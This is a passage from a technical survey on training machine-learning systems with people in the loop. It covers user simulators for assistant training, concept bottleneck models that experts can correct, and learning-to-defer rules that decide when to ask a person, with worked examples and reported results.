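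These results suggest fine-tuning a simulator on data from people doing the task the assistant will face. For customer service, that means collecting customer service conversations, which are much harder to obtain than public chats.

### Attempts to calibrate the simulator

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the biases they had found and asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

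*AutoSim* (2026) describes the same difficulty with simulated users of a search assistant. The simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one message of each kind, a classifier could tell which was simulated about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts that asked for short messages or included real examples changed the averages, but the classifier was still right at least 85% of the time. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap.

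Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, explain why small errors matter in long conversations. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the simulator's responses differ from real ones at turn $i$, let $H$ be the number of turns and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per turn. The assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$, then satisfy

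$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An error in the first turn matters most because it affects every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same at each turn, the sum is $15\,\delta$ for five turns and $55\,\delta$ for ten, so doubling the length almost quadruples the possible gap. This worst case assumes a reward at every turn. When only the final result earns a reward, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the limit on the gap grows, by the same reasoning, in proportion to the number of turns.

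Those experiments trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents and help with mathematics problems. Training with a simulator that only followed a prompt lowered the similarity of the edited documents to the target from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a fine-tuned simulator raised it to 34.6. Training on fixed conversations without a simulator gave 33.8, and the difference from 34.6 is within the variation between runs. In mathematics, both simulators improved accuracy, from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted one and to 91.5% with the fine-tuned one.

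Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as calibration to human behaviour, but the conversations they used came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. They found that a small simulator improves when it imitates a big one. The resulting assistant may not be better for people, though, since Suh and colleagues gained little from larger role-players.

Other groups train the simulator itself by reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge model critiques each simulated response, for instance for being too polite. The simulator sees the critique and tries again, and training uses both attempts so that it learns to do better without the critique. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a test of user simulation, compared with 0.575 for GPT-5.4. The test measures the simulator's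 behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about assistants trained with that simulator.

*MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer to measuring usefulness. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator was trained on human conversations and then, through reinforcement learning, to show 13 realistic habits. Agents trained with it in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator when both were tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users. The simulator can also turn its private reasoning and later messages into advice on the agent's earlier replies, so the agent gets feedback on individual words instead of one score at the end. This resembles the hints that Cursor inserts at faulty steps. But if the simulator's reasoning differs from a real user's, this detailed feedback will be wrong.

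In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator also supplies the reward. Assistants trained this way met more of WildBench's requirements than those trained with an outside judge, and training took much less computing. Simulated customers rated their agents generously in Zhou and colleagues' study, so such a reward needs checking against people's ratings before anyone relies on it.

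A user simulator needs refitting too, because the assistant's replies change during training. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically releasing the assistant and retraining the simulator on people's responses, though this requires some of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid. They also suggest starting each simulated conversation from the middle of a real one and continuing for only a turn or two, so that errors have little time to build up. But with a short continuation, as with CollabLLM's window, the assistant gets no credit for a question whose benefit comes after the cutoff.

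## Classifiers whose intermediate concepts a person can correct

A user simulator has to imitate replies that could take almost any form. Training is much easier when the person can only correct a fixed list of values and the training data contain the right value for each. Each model on either side of the person then has its own training targets, and nobody needs to take part in training.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes such a system for knee X-rays. One model scores each X-ray on ten *concepts* that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second model receives only those ten scores, which are the bottleneck, and predicts the severity of the arthritis from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is just a flaw in the image, she can change its score, and the second model predicts again.

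Here the first model is the upstream module, $g_\theta$, and the second is the downstream module, $f_\phi$. The first model's message is the list of scores, $m = g_\theta(x)$, and the response $r$ is the same list after any corrections.

### Three ways to train the two models

Each training X-ray comes with the true concepts $c$ and the true grade $y$. Let $L_C$ be the loss for wrong concepts and $L_Y$ the loss for a wrong grade. *Independent training* fits each model to the true values:

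$$\min_\theta \sum L_C\big(g_\theta(x), c\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\phi \sum L_Y\big(f_\phi(c), y\big)$$

*Sequential training* fits the first model in the same way, freezes it, and fits the second model to its scores:

$$\min_\phi \sum L_Y\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x)), y\big)$$

*Joint training* fits both models at once:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \sum \Big[L_Y\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g_\theta(x), c\big)\Big]$$

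The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the grade. The final error reaches the first model only in joint training. Ordinary backpropagation can carry it there because no person intervenes between the two models during training.

Each scheme therefore contains an assumption about how much the person will correct. Independent training prepares the second model for someone who corrects every mistake ($r = c$), while sequential and joint training prepare it for someone who changes nothing ($r = m$). Real users will mostly correct a few concepts and leave the rest.

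Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photos of birds. For the birds, the first model scores 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black, and the second picks one of 200 species.

| Training | Knees: error in grade | Knees: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
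| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| One network trained without concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

(The knee figures are root-mean-square errors.) When nobody corrects the concepts, the bottleneck doesn't increase error on the knees and increases it by a few percentage points on the birds, and joint training looks like the best choice.

### The ranking after corrections

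Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Once they had replaced all ten, the independently trained model had the lowest error, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. Corrections also helped it most on the birds. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, repeated the knee experiment, and their independently trained model had an error of 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with true ones. (A figure caption in their paper gives the opposite ranking of Koh and colleagues' schemes, but their main text agrees with the original.)

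To see why the ranking changes, suppose the first model scores every bone spur one grade too low. Sequential training teaches the second model to add the missing grade back. When a radiologist corrects a 1 to a 2, the second model still adds a grade and treats the spur as a 3. A second model trained independently treats the 1 as correct, so it underestimates the arthritis at first but assesses it correctly after the radiologist's correction.

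Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, say that sequential training has the advantage of giving the second model the same kind of input in training and in use. This is true only until someone makes a correction.

Some of the difference on the birds may be due to how the researchers entered the corrections. In the sequential and joint models, the second model takes raw scores that have no fixed maximum, so "yes, the wings are black" has no obvious numerical value. For a "yes", Koh and colleagues entered a score near the top of the range seen in training. A joint model that used probabilities instead responded better to corrections but had a higher error before any correction (22.4%).

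Corrections can also make predictions worse. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that replacing predicted concepts with their true values raised the error of sequential and joint models on a dataset of skin conditions, no matter how they chose which concepts to correct. Koh and colleagues had already seen this on the knee data with a joint model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gives the concepts very little weight.

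### Scores that contain more than the concept

Margeloiu and colleagues found a likely reason by training knee models with only one concept each. The true value of their tenth concept predicts arthritis poorly on its own, with an error of 0.80. A jointly trained model that could pass on only its score for this concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The score must therefore have contained a lot of information about the arthritis besides the concept itself, which researchers call *information leakage*.

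Joint training can make a correct edit harmful. Suppose 100 knees all have a bone spur, and 60 of them have severe arthritis while 40 have mild arthritis. If the second model's only input were whether a spur is present, it could do no better than predict "severe" every time, and it would be right about 60 knees. Joint training can instead lead the first model to score the spur 0.9 when the arthritis is severe and 0.6 when it is mild. The second model learns to predict "severe" only when the score is above 0.75, and gets all 100 right.

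A radiologist looks at one of the mild cases. The first model gives a 60% chance of a spur, but she can see the spur clearly, so she changes the score to 1. The second model then wrongly switches to "severe". If she did this for every knee, accuracy would fall from 100% to 60%, even though each edit was correct.

A test of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, because 0.9 and 0.6 both count as correctly detecting the spur. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes pairs of models that have similar accuracy but leak different amounts of information.

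Training on the joint loss encourages the leak. The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right answer. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for spurs that are really there add an average of $0.6 \times 0.105 + 0.4 \times 0.511 = 0.27$ to the concept loss, but they reduce the average loss on the final answer from 0.67, the best possible without the leak, to nearly zero. Leaking therefore lowers the joint loss whenever $\lambda$ is below $0.67/0.27 \approx 2.5$. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 would convey the same information while adding only a tenth as much to the concept loss, provided the second model is sensitive enough to tell them apart. They would lower the joint loss for any $\lambda$ below about 25. Raising $\lambda$ makes the leak smaller but may not stop it. The final loss gives the first model credit for a signal that a person's correction will erase.

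Some information leaks even when the first model never learns from the final answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributes this to *soft* concepts, which are scores anywhere between 0 and 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which the first model scores whether a handwritten digit is each of only two of the ten digits, and the second model uses those scores to tell odd from even. The scores should be useless for images of the other eight digits, but small differences between them preserve some of the structure of the image.

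*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the uncertainty about the label that the soft scores $\hat c$ remove beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ already remove:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

For the 100 knees, the first term is 0.97 bits and the second is zero, so the leakage is 0.97 bits.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This prevents the leak, but Shin and colleagues found that it also raises the error before anyone corrects a concept, just as it would lower accuracy in the knee example to 60%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes excess information during training, and the resulting models improved steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

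*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing leakage altogether. Most real lists of concepts are *incomplete*, meaning that even knowing every concept perfectly would not determine the answer. A model with such a list can't be accurate without some leakage. I see no way to avoid this in the knee example, where the spur alone doesn't determine the grade.

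 The practical goal is then to keep the extra information somewhere that a correction won't erase it.

### Training with simulated corrections

*Concept embedding models* do this by computing two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The second model receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present. When a radiologist confirms a spur, it receives only the "present" list. That list can still differ between severe and mild cases, so the correction preserves the extra information.

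Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argue that models respond badly to corrections because they never encounter any in training. Their method, IntCEM, adds simulated corrections to a concept embedding model. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It replaces each predicted concept with its true value with a probability of 25%.
2. It corrects up to six more concepts, one at a time. A small network chooses them, and learns to pick the correction that most raises the probability of the right answer.
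3. It computes the loss on the final answer before and after these $T$ extra corrections, and combines the two:

$$\frac{L_{\text{before}} + \gamma^T L_{\text{after}}}{1+\gamma^T}$$

With $\gamma = 1.1$, the loss after six corrections counts $1.1^6 \approx 1.8$ times as much as the loss before them. The simulated person is always right. Backpropagation can run through the whole procedure because each correction only substitutes a known number.

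Without corrections, IntCEM identified 78.0% of the birds, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. With corrections, it beat every other model on all five tasks. Correcting a random quarter of the bird concepts improved its accuracy by about 10%. However, it leaked more information than the other models, and because it was trained to follow corrections, it was also more responsive to malicious edits.

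The choice of concept matters as well. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error on birds, but only 12 when they started with those the model was least sure about. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, also consider how much each concept affects the answer and what it costs to ask. (Deciding whether to consult a person at all is a separate problem.)

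Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 proposal is to train on the loss after correcting *all* the concepts. But a model may have hundreds, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that users will usually correct only a few. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

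where $R_S$ is the average loss after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ the average loss without one.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse, even if the second model is perfect. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two grades, 2 for joint narrowing and 1 for bone spurs, and the first model swaps them, reporting 1 and 2. The total is still correct at 3. If a radiologist corrects only the narrowing grade, the total becomes 4. If she then corrects the spurs grade, it returns to 3. When the first model makes this mistake regularly, its errors cancel until someone fixes one of them. A loss computed only on fully corrected concepts is zero here, so training on it leaves the models unchanged.

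Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. In their experiments, training on full corrections reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. Adding the penalty made harm from partial corrections substantially rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy. They also proved that harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model almost exactly meets two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. The conditions are that the extra channel contains everything relevant that the concepts miss, and that information about each concept stays in its own score.

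Another approach lets one correction update related concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) predicts how the concepts vary together and trains with random simulated corrections that update this joint prediction. In the mixed-up grades example, a model that had learned how the two errors go together could lower the spur grade when the radiologist raised the narrowing grade.

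According to *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), earlier work found that models which let information bypass the concepts can fail on unfamiliar images, even after someone replaces every predicted concept with the true one.

### Corrections from real people

Nearly all of these results use dataset labels in place of a person, which makes corrections look more useful than they probably are. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote. A complete set of "true" values therefore nearly identifies the species, and Shin and colleagues found that using them reduced the error on birds to zero. On the skin dataset, about 29% of answers were still wrong when every concept was set to its true value.

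Someone looking at a single photo can't provide such values. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and a person who correctly reports white may push the model towards the wrong species. Hidden body parts are also a problem. Some researchers enter 0 for a concept that isn't visible, so a black wing that is out of view is recorded as not black. When Shin and colleagues did this on photos where the model already had every concept right, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

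Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photos each and to express any doubt by spreading probabilities over the options they found plausible. The descriptions covered 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but a few people's were far off. On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much.

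When the researchers fed these answers to concept embedding models, some improved the prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong. Training on uncertain concept labels partly helped, but in simulations, too much uncertainty in those labels made the models worse.

These people answered questions about photos without seeing what the model did with their answers. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested the full loop, in which people could move a slider for each concept and watch the prediction change. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images each. Seven used the sliders and made 93 edits, but only 14 edits changed the model's prediction. The edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly did not improve. Participants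 who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or one that the researchers had deliberately weakened. Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 did. Among players with the weakened model and no other aids, those who made edits chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the accurate model, those who made edits did worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. Players chose whether to edit, so the two groups may have differed in skill. Over the whole study, the benefit of editing was not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts without being able to change them did significantly improve play, compared with seeing only the suggested move.

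Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighed the concepts differently from the people who corrected them. They also cite an earlier recommender for text documents, where users' edits improved accuracy by 20% to 47%. Users of a recommender are probably the best judges of their own interests, but a model can associate a "plaque" with different diagnoses than a dermatologist would.

Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 blackjack edits as adjustments rather than corrections, meaning that players were unsure of the concept or were testing how the model would respond. Players reversed 60 edits. A developer who saved every edit as a new concept label would therefore train the first model on many values the players never believed.

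## A classifier and the rule that decides when to ask a person

A radiologist who corrects concepts has to look at every X-ray. When people have time for only some cases, a *routing rule* can send each case to either a classifier or a person for an answer. Researchers call training such systems *learning to defer*.

Suppose a clinic has 100 scans to read, 60 of type 1 and 40 of type 2. The rule can tell the types apart, and the clinic can choose between two classifiers.

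| Share of right answers | Type 1 (60 scans) | Type 2 (40 scans) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Model A | 75% | 95% | 83% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 78% |

Model A is the more accurate classifier. But it is more accurate than the person on both types, so the rule never sends a scan to the person, and the team gets 83 scans right. With model B, the rule leaves type 1 to the classifier and sends type 2 to the person. B gets 54 scans right and the person gets 36 right, so the team gets 90 right.

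Each question also takes the person's time. If one question counts against the team as much as $c$ wrong answers, the team with B scores $90 - 40c$, which is higher than A's 83 when $c$ is below 0.175.

A model that scored 90% on type 1 and 95% on type 2 would be better than either, alone or in a team. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the general result that the ideal classifier picks the most probable label for every case, whatever the person is good at. Accuracy and teamwork therefore conflict only when the classifier is too small or has too little data to be good at everything.

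### Training the classifier and the rule together

A clinic that trains the classifier first will end up with A, and a rule trained afterwards will then never ask. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, proposed training both for the result of the team. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the rule asks the person about case $x$, $r$ the person's answer, $f(x)$ the classifier's, and $u(y,\cdot)$ the value of an answer when the truth is $y$. The objective to maximise is

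$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,q(x)\,(u(y,r)-c) + (1-q(x))\,u(y,f(x))\,\big]$$

Ordinary training considers only $u(y,f(x))$, as though $q$ were always zero.

Yes-or-no decisions and right-or-wrong answers have no useful slopes, so Wilder and colleagues let $q$ take any value between 0 and 1 during training and replaced $u$ with a smooth loss $\ell$ on predicted probabilities. The most direct version is

$$q(x)\,\ell(y,r) + (1-q(x))\,\ell(y,f(x)) + c\,q(x)$$

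This often trained unstably. Their informal explanation is that the predictions and the rule can change sharply between neighbouring regions of the data, which makes the training signal change rapidly as well. They switched to a *combined loss*, which blends the two answers first and scores the blend:

$$\ell\big(y,\; q(x)\,r + (1-q(x))\,f(x)\big) + c\,q(x)$$

Here $r$ is a prediction that puts all its probability on the person's answer. Suppose the person is right, $q = 0.5$, there is no penalty for asking, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. If the classifier's probability for the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the slope with respect to $q$ goes from −0.1 to −4.6 under the direct loss, but only from −0.1 to −2.0 under the combined loss. If the person is wrong, the direct loss is infinite but the combined loss is still finite.

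When the person is right and $q$ is close to 1, the classifier's prediction hardly affects the combined loss, so training concentrates on the other cases. This favours B over A. But the blend also introduces a bias, because with this logarithmic loss the classifier's slope isn't reduced when the person is wrong, even if $q$ is nearly 1. Training then devotes some of the classifier's limited capacity to cases where nobody will use its answer.

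Nobody uses the blend itself either, so Wilder and colleagues turn $q$ into a decision. The system asks the person when $q$ exceeds $(1-q)$ times the classifier's highest probability. With $q = 0.4$, it asks if that probability is 0.6 ($0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36 < 0.4$) but not if it is 0.95 ($0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57 > 0.4$).

Joint training can still fail to find the better team. Suppose training could turn A into B gradually, with accuracy rising steadily on type 1 and falling steadily on type 2. For the first seventh of the way, the classifier is still at least as good as the person on type 2, so asking doesn't help, and the team's accuracy drops from 83% to 82.3%. After that, it climbs towards 90%. Training that begins at A and takes small steps would stay at A. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a related result from 2023 that training with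 established joint losses could fail to find a good linear classifier and rule even when some pair made no errors. Newer losses are guaranteed to avoid this particular failure.

### Handing over the case or asking for information

Wilder and colleagues' general formula lets a model combine the person's answer with its own, but they got better results by adopting the person's answer. Doing so can waste what the model knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible labels that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact, for example from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor knows the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the labels to two and will guess right half the time, so no rule for choosing which of them answers can exceed 50% accuracy. If the doctor tells the model the second fact, the model is always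 right.

The method trains a second classifier that takes the person's input along with the case. When the number of questions is limited, the best rule is to ask about the cases where this second classifier is expected to reduce the loss most.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on two tasks with recorded human answers. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers used one volunteer's label as the person's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. The other task, CAMELYON16, was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A panel of pathologists had read its 127 slides under time pressure, and another pathologist had read them with unlimited time.

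A second version, tested alongside the one that uses only the combined loss, estimates how much asking the person would improve accuracy. One network predicts the label, a second predicts the person's answer (a learned user model), and a third predicts the label given that answer. Suppose the first network gives a 60% chance of cancer, and the second gives a 60% chance that the person will say "cancer" and a 40% chance of "no cancer". The third network puts the chance of cancer at 90% after the first answer and 15% after the second, so a prediction of "no cancer" in the second case would be right 85% of the time. Expected accuracy after asking is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 88\%$, up from 60%, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.28. The networks can be trained separately, each on its own target, or jointly, by backpropagating the combined loss through the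 whole calculation.

| Task and size of the networks | Average reduction in loss from joint training |
|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies, two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% |
| Lymph nodes, one layer | 4.5% |
| Lymph nodes, two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% |
| Lymph nodes, two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% |

(The loss is errors plus a penalty for questions.) The benefit shrinks as the networks grow, as the clinic example would suggest. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the benefit was larger, at 1.7% for the largest lymph-node networks. With only 127 slides, many of the lymph-node differences could be due to chance.

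Joint training also shifted the model's errors as expected. More than 68% of the panel's errors fell in a region containing 10% of the slides. In that region, the separately trained model was wrong 29% of the time, while the jointly trained model made no errors. But the joint model made more errors on slides that people read almost perfectly.

### Joint losses that damage the classifier

Most later work used a different joint loss, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. It treats "ask the person" as one more class, so that a single network output covers every label and every available person. With several people, this weakens the classifier. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, showed that the loss teaches the network to give label $y$ the probability

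$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1+\sum_j \text{Acc}_j(x)}$$

where $\text{Acc}_j(x)$ is the chance that person $j$ gets the case right. Suppose a scan has an 80% chance of showing cancer and a 20% chance of not showing it. With one person who is right 90% of the time, the targets are 0.42 and 0.11. With eight such people they are 0.10 and 0.02, and from limited data the network can easily confuse the two.

On MiceBone, an image dataset with labels from real annotators, the system's error rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight. In theory, adding annotators should not raise the error, because the rule can ignore them. Liu and colleagues changed the loss to reward only one correct annotator per case, the one the network currently scores highest, and the error then fell from 15.2% to 13.4%.

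The strongest recent comparison is in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), which goes further by separating classification from the decision to ask a person. It trains the classifier on the right labels with an ordinary loss, and uses separate outputs to predict whether each person will be right. The system asks the person with the highest predicted accuracy if that accuracy exceeds the classifier's highest probability. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

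| Training | Photos, 8 simulated annotators | Photos, 32 simulated annotators | Forest types, 5 other models to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Separate losses | 91.8% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| Original joint loss | 81.5% | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| Best of four later losses | 90.1% | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Only training with separate losses improved on a classifier working alone. In the forest result, however, routing lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, because the classifier trained with separate losses was right 94.1% of the time by itself.

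Montreuil and colleagues also ran a test with human annotators. With five of them, all the methods scored between 95.0% and 96.0%, compared with 88.9% for the classifier alone. The main advantage of separate losses was that the system asked the annotators about only 48% of the images, while the other methods asked about 61% or more. Each annotator had typically labelled about 200 of the dataset's 10,000 images. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, so most of the "human" answers were artificial.

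The best-performing method trains its classifier for accuracy and would select A for the clinic. It did best because the joint losses harmed the classifier more than any gain in teamwork could offset. The comparison didn't include Wilder and colleagues' combined loss, so their result for small networks may still hold.

Cost also favours separate training. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining a large model can be too expensive, so many teams keep it fixed and learn only the rule. For a fixed classifier, the best rule is to ask the person whenever the classifier's expected loss is at least $c$ higher than theirs.

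In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoid training even the rule. They use the classifier to list the plausible labels, accept its answer if there is only one, and otherwise ask the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. On images of skin lesions with simulated experts, this method reached 89.6% accuracy with about a tenth of the expert labels. Training with a standard joint loss reached 84.5% from scratch and 89.2% when the classifier was first trained alone, though the second figure took 50 extra rounds of training.

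### Why recorded answers are enough

None of these methods needs a score-function estimator or live users. Write the relaxed team loss with parameters $\theta$ for the rule and $\phi$ for the classifier. Its gradient for the rule is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta q_\theta(x)\,\big(\ell(y,r) + c - \ell(y,f_\phi(x))\big)\Big]$$

The records contain $x$, $y$ and $r$ for every case, and the program can compute everything else. They cover both options, because the person's answer is on file if the rule asks for it and isn't needed if the rule doesn't. In the repair service, by contrast, nobody knew how a customer would have responded to the other display.

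This works because the person sees the case, not the model's output. In the terms used for the repair service, the message is the case itself, which training doesn't change. So the answer $r$ is a constant, and no derivative has to pass through the person.

Suppose the clinic now tries to help the person by showing B's answer next to each type 2 scan. Advice changes decisions, as the loan and explanation studies found. Assume that the person and B make independent errors, and that when exactly one of them is right, the person goes with B half the time. Accuracy on type 2 then falls from 90% to

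$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 75\%$$

The team gets 84 scans right, but the estimate from the old records is still 90. Every change to B now also changes the person's answers, so the problem of the missing derivative returns.

### When the rule tires the person out

Even without advice, the rule affects people through the number of cases it sends them. Suppose the person reads the first 20 type 2 scans with 90% accuracy and the rest with 50%. Sending all 40 gives 28 right answers, while sending 20 and leaving the others to B gives 30. A rule applied to each scan separately can't account for this, because the right decision depends on how many scans the person has already read.

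Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add the number of cases the person has already handled to the rule's input. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. In their model, the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then declines as they tire. Because each case sent to the person affects their accuracy on all later ones, the researchers train the rule by reinforcement learning, with limits on the share of cases the person gets.

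Their rule was more accurate than earlier methods for the same share of cases. But the fatigue was simulated, using curves based on psychological research, and the simulated person recovered only between sessions. Recorded answers could also understate a person's accuracy. If the clinic's records come from one person reading all 100 scans, the same person might do better with only 40.

### Cases the person never saw

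Once a routing rule is in use, new records contain the person's answers only for the cases the rule sent to them. Suppose the clinic's old rule sent the person half of the type 1 scans and a tenth of the type 2 scans, chosen at random within each type. The records then contain 30 answers on type 1 scans, 21 of them right, and 4 on type 2 scans, 3.6 of them right on average. The person's accuracy in these records is $24.6/34 = 72\%$, although it would be 78% over all 100 scans.

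Importance weights, which YouTube used for its recommendations, can correct this. Here each weight is one over the probability that the old rule would send the case, so type 1 answers count twice and type 2 answers ten times:

$$\frac{21 \times 2 + 3.6 \times 10}{100} = 78\%$$

The estimate is noisy, though, since four answers now represent 40 scans.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, deal with a harder version, in which the right answer is missing too. The records show only what a person did and what came of it. For example, a court can find out whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases the prisoner. Let $a_i$ be the recorded action, $R_i$ the result, $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability that the new model takes action $a$, and $\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$ the estimated probability that people took it. The team objective becomes

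$$\sum_i \Big[\, q(x_i)\,(R_i - c) + (1-q(x_i))\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,R_i \Big]$$

The first term needs no weight, because people made all the recorded decisions and would presumably decide the same way again. The second term estimates what the model would have achieved. Suppose doctors gave 80 of 100 similar patients one drug and 20 another, and the second drug helped 14 of the 20. For a model that always chooses the second drug, those 20 records get a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ and the rest get zero. The estimate is $14 \times 5/100 = 70\%$, which matches the drug's success rate among the 20 patients who took it.

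When the rule also chooses among several people, each result gets another weight based on how likely the chosen person was to receive the case. Gao and colleagues capped the weights, as YouTube did.

The tests used fully labelled datasets, with the outcomes of the actions not taken hidden. On images labelled by 18 crowd workers, with a cost of 0.3 per question, the workers alone earned a total reward of 53.8 and the algorithm alone earned 66.5. Adding a rule for when to ask a worker to the already trained algorithm raised the reward to 77.1, and training the two together raised it to 79.2. With a larger network, the reward was 86.3 with the rule added afterwards and 86.4 with joint training, so the advantage of joint training again disappeared as the classifier improved. On a second dataset, with five workers and no cost for asking, joint training scored 250.3, the same as people scored without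 the algorithm. Letting the rule choose which worker to ask raised the reward to 270.4, and the rule never chose the least accurate of the five.

The correction assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the result. If doctors gave the second drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody wrote that down, the 70% partly reflects the patients' strength. This assumption is awkward for a system meant to use human judgement, because people are often worth asking because of what they know that the records leave out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such private knowledge from their method.

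Weighting also can't make up for a kind of case that the old rule never sent to a person. A clinic that has used model A for a year has no recent answers from people on either type of scan, so it can't tell from its records that B would make a better team with the person. It could find out by sending the person a few randomly chosen scans of each type. Choosing at random would also ensure that no unrecorded reason affected which scans the person saw.

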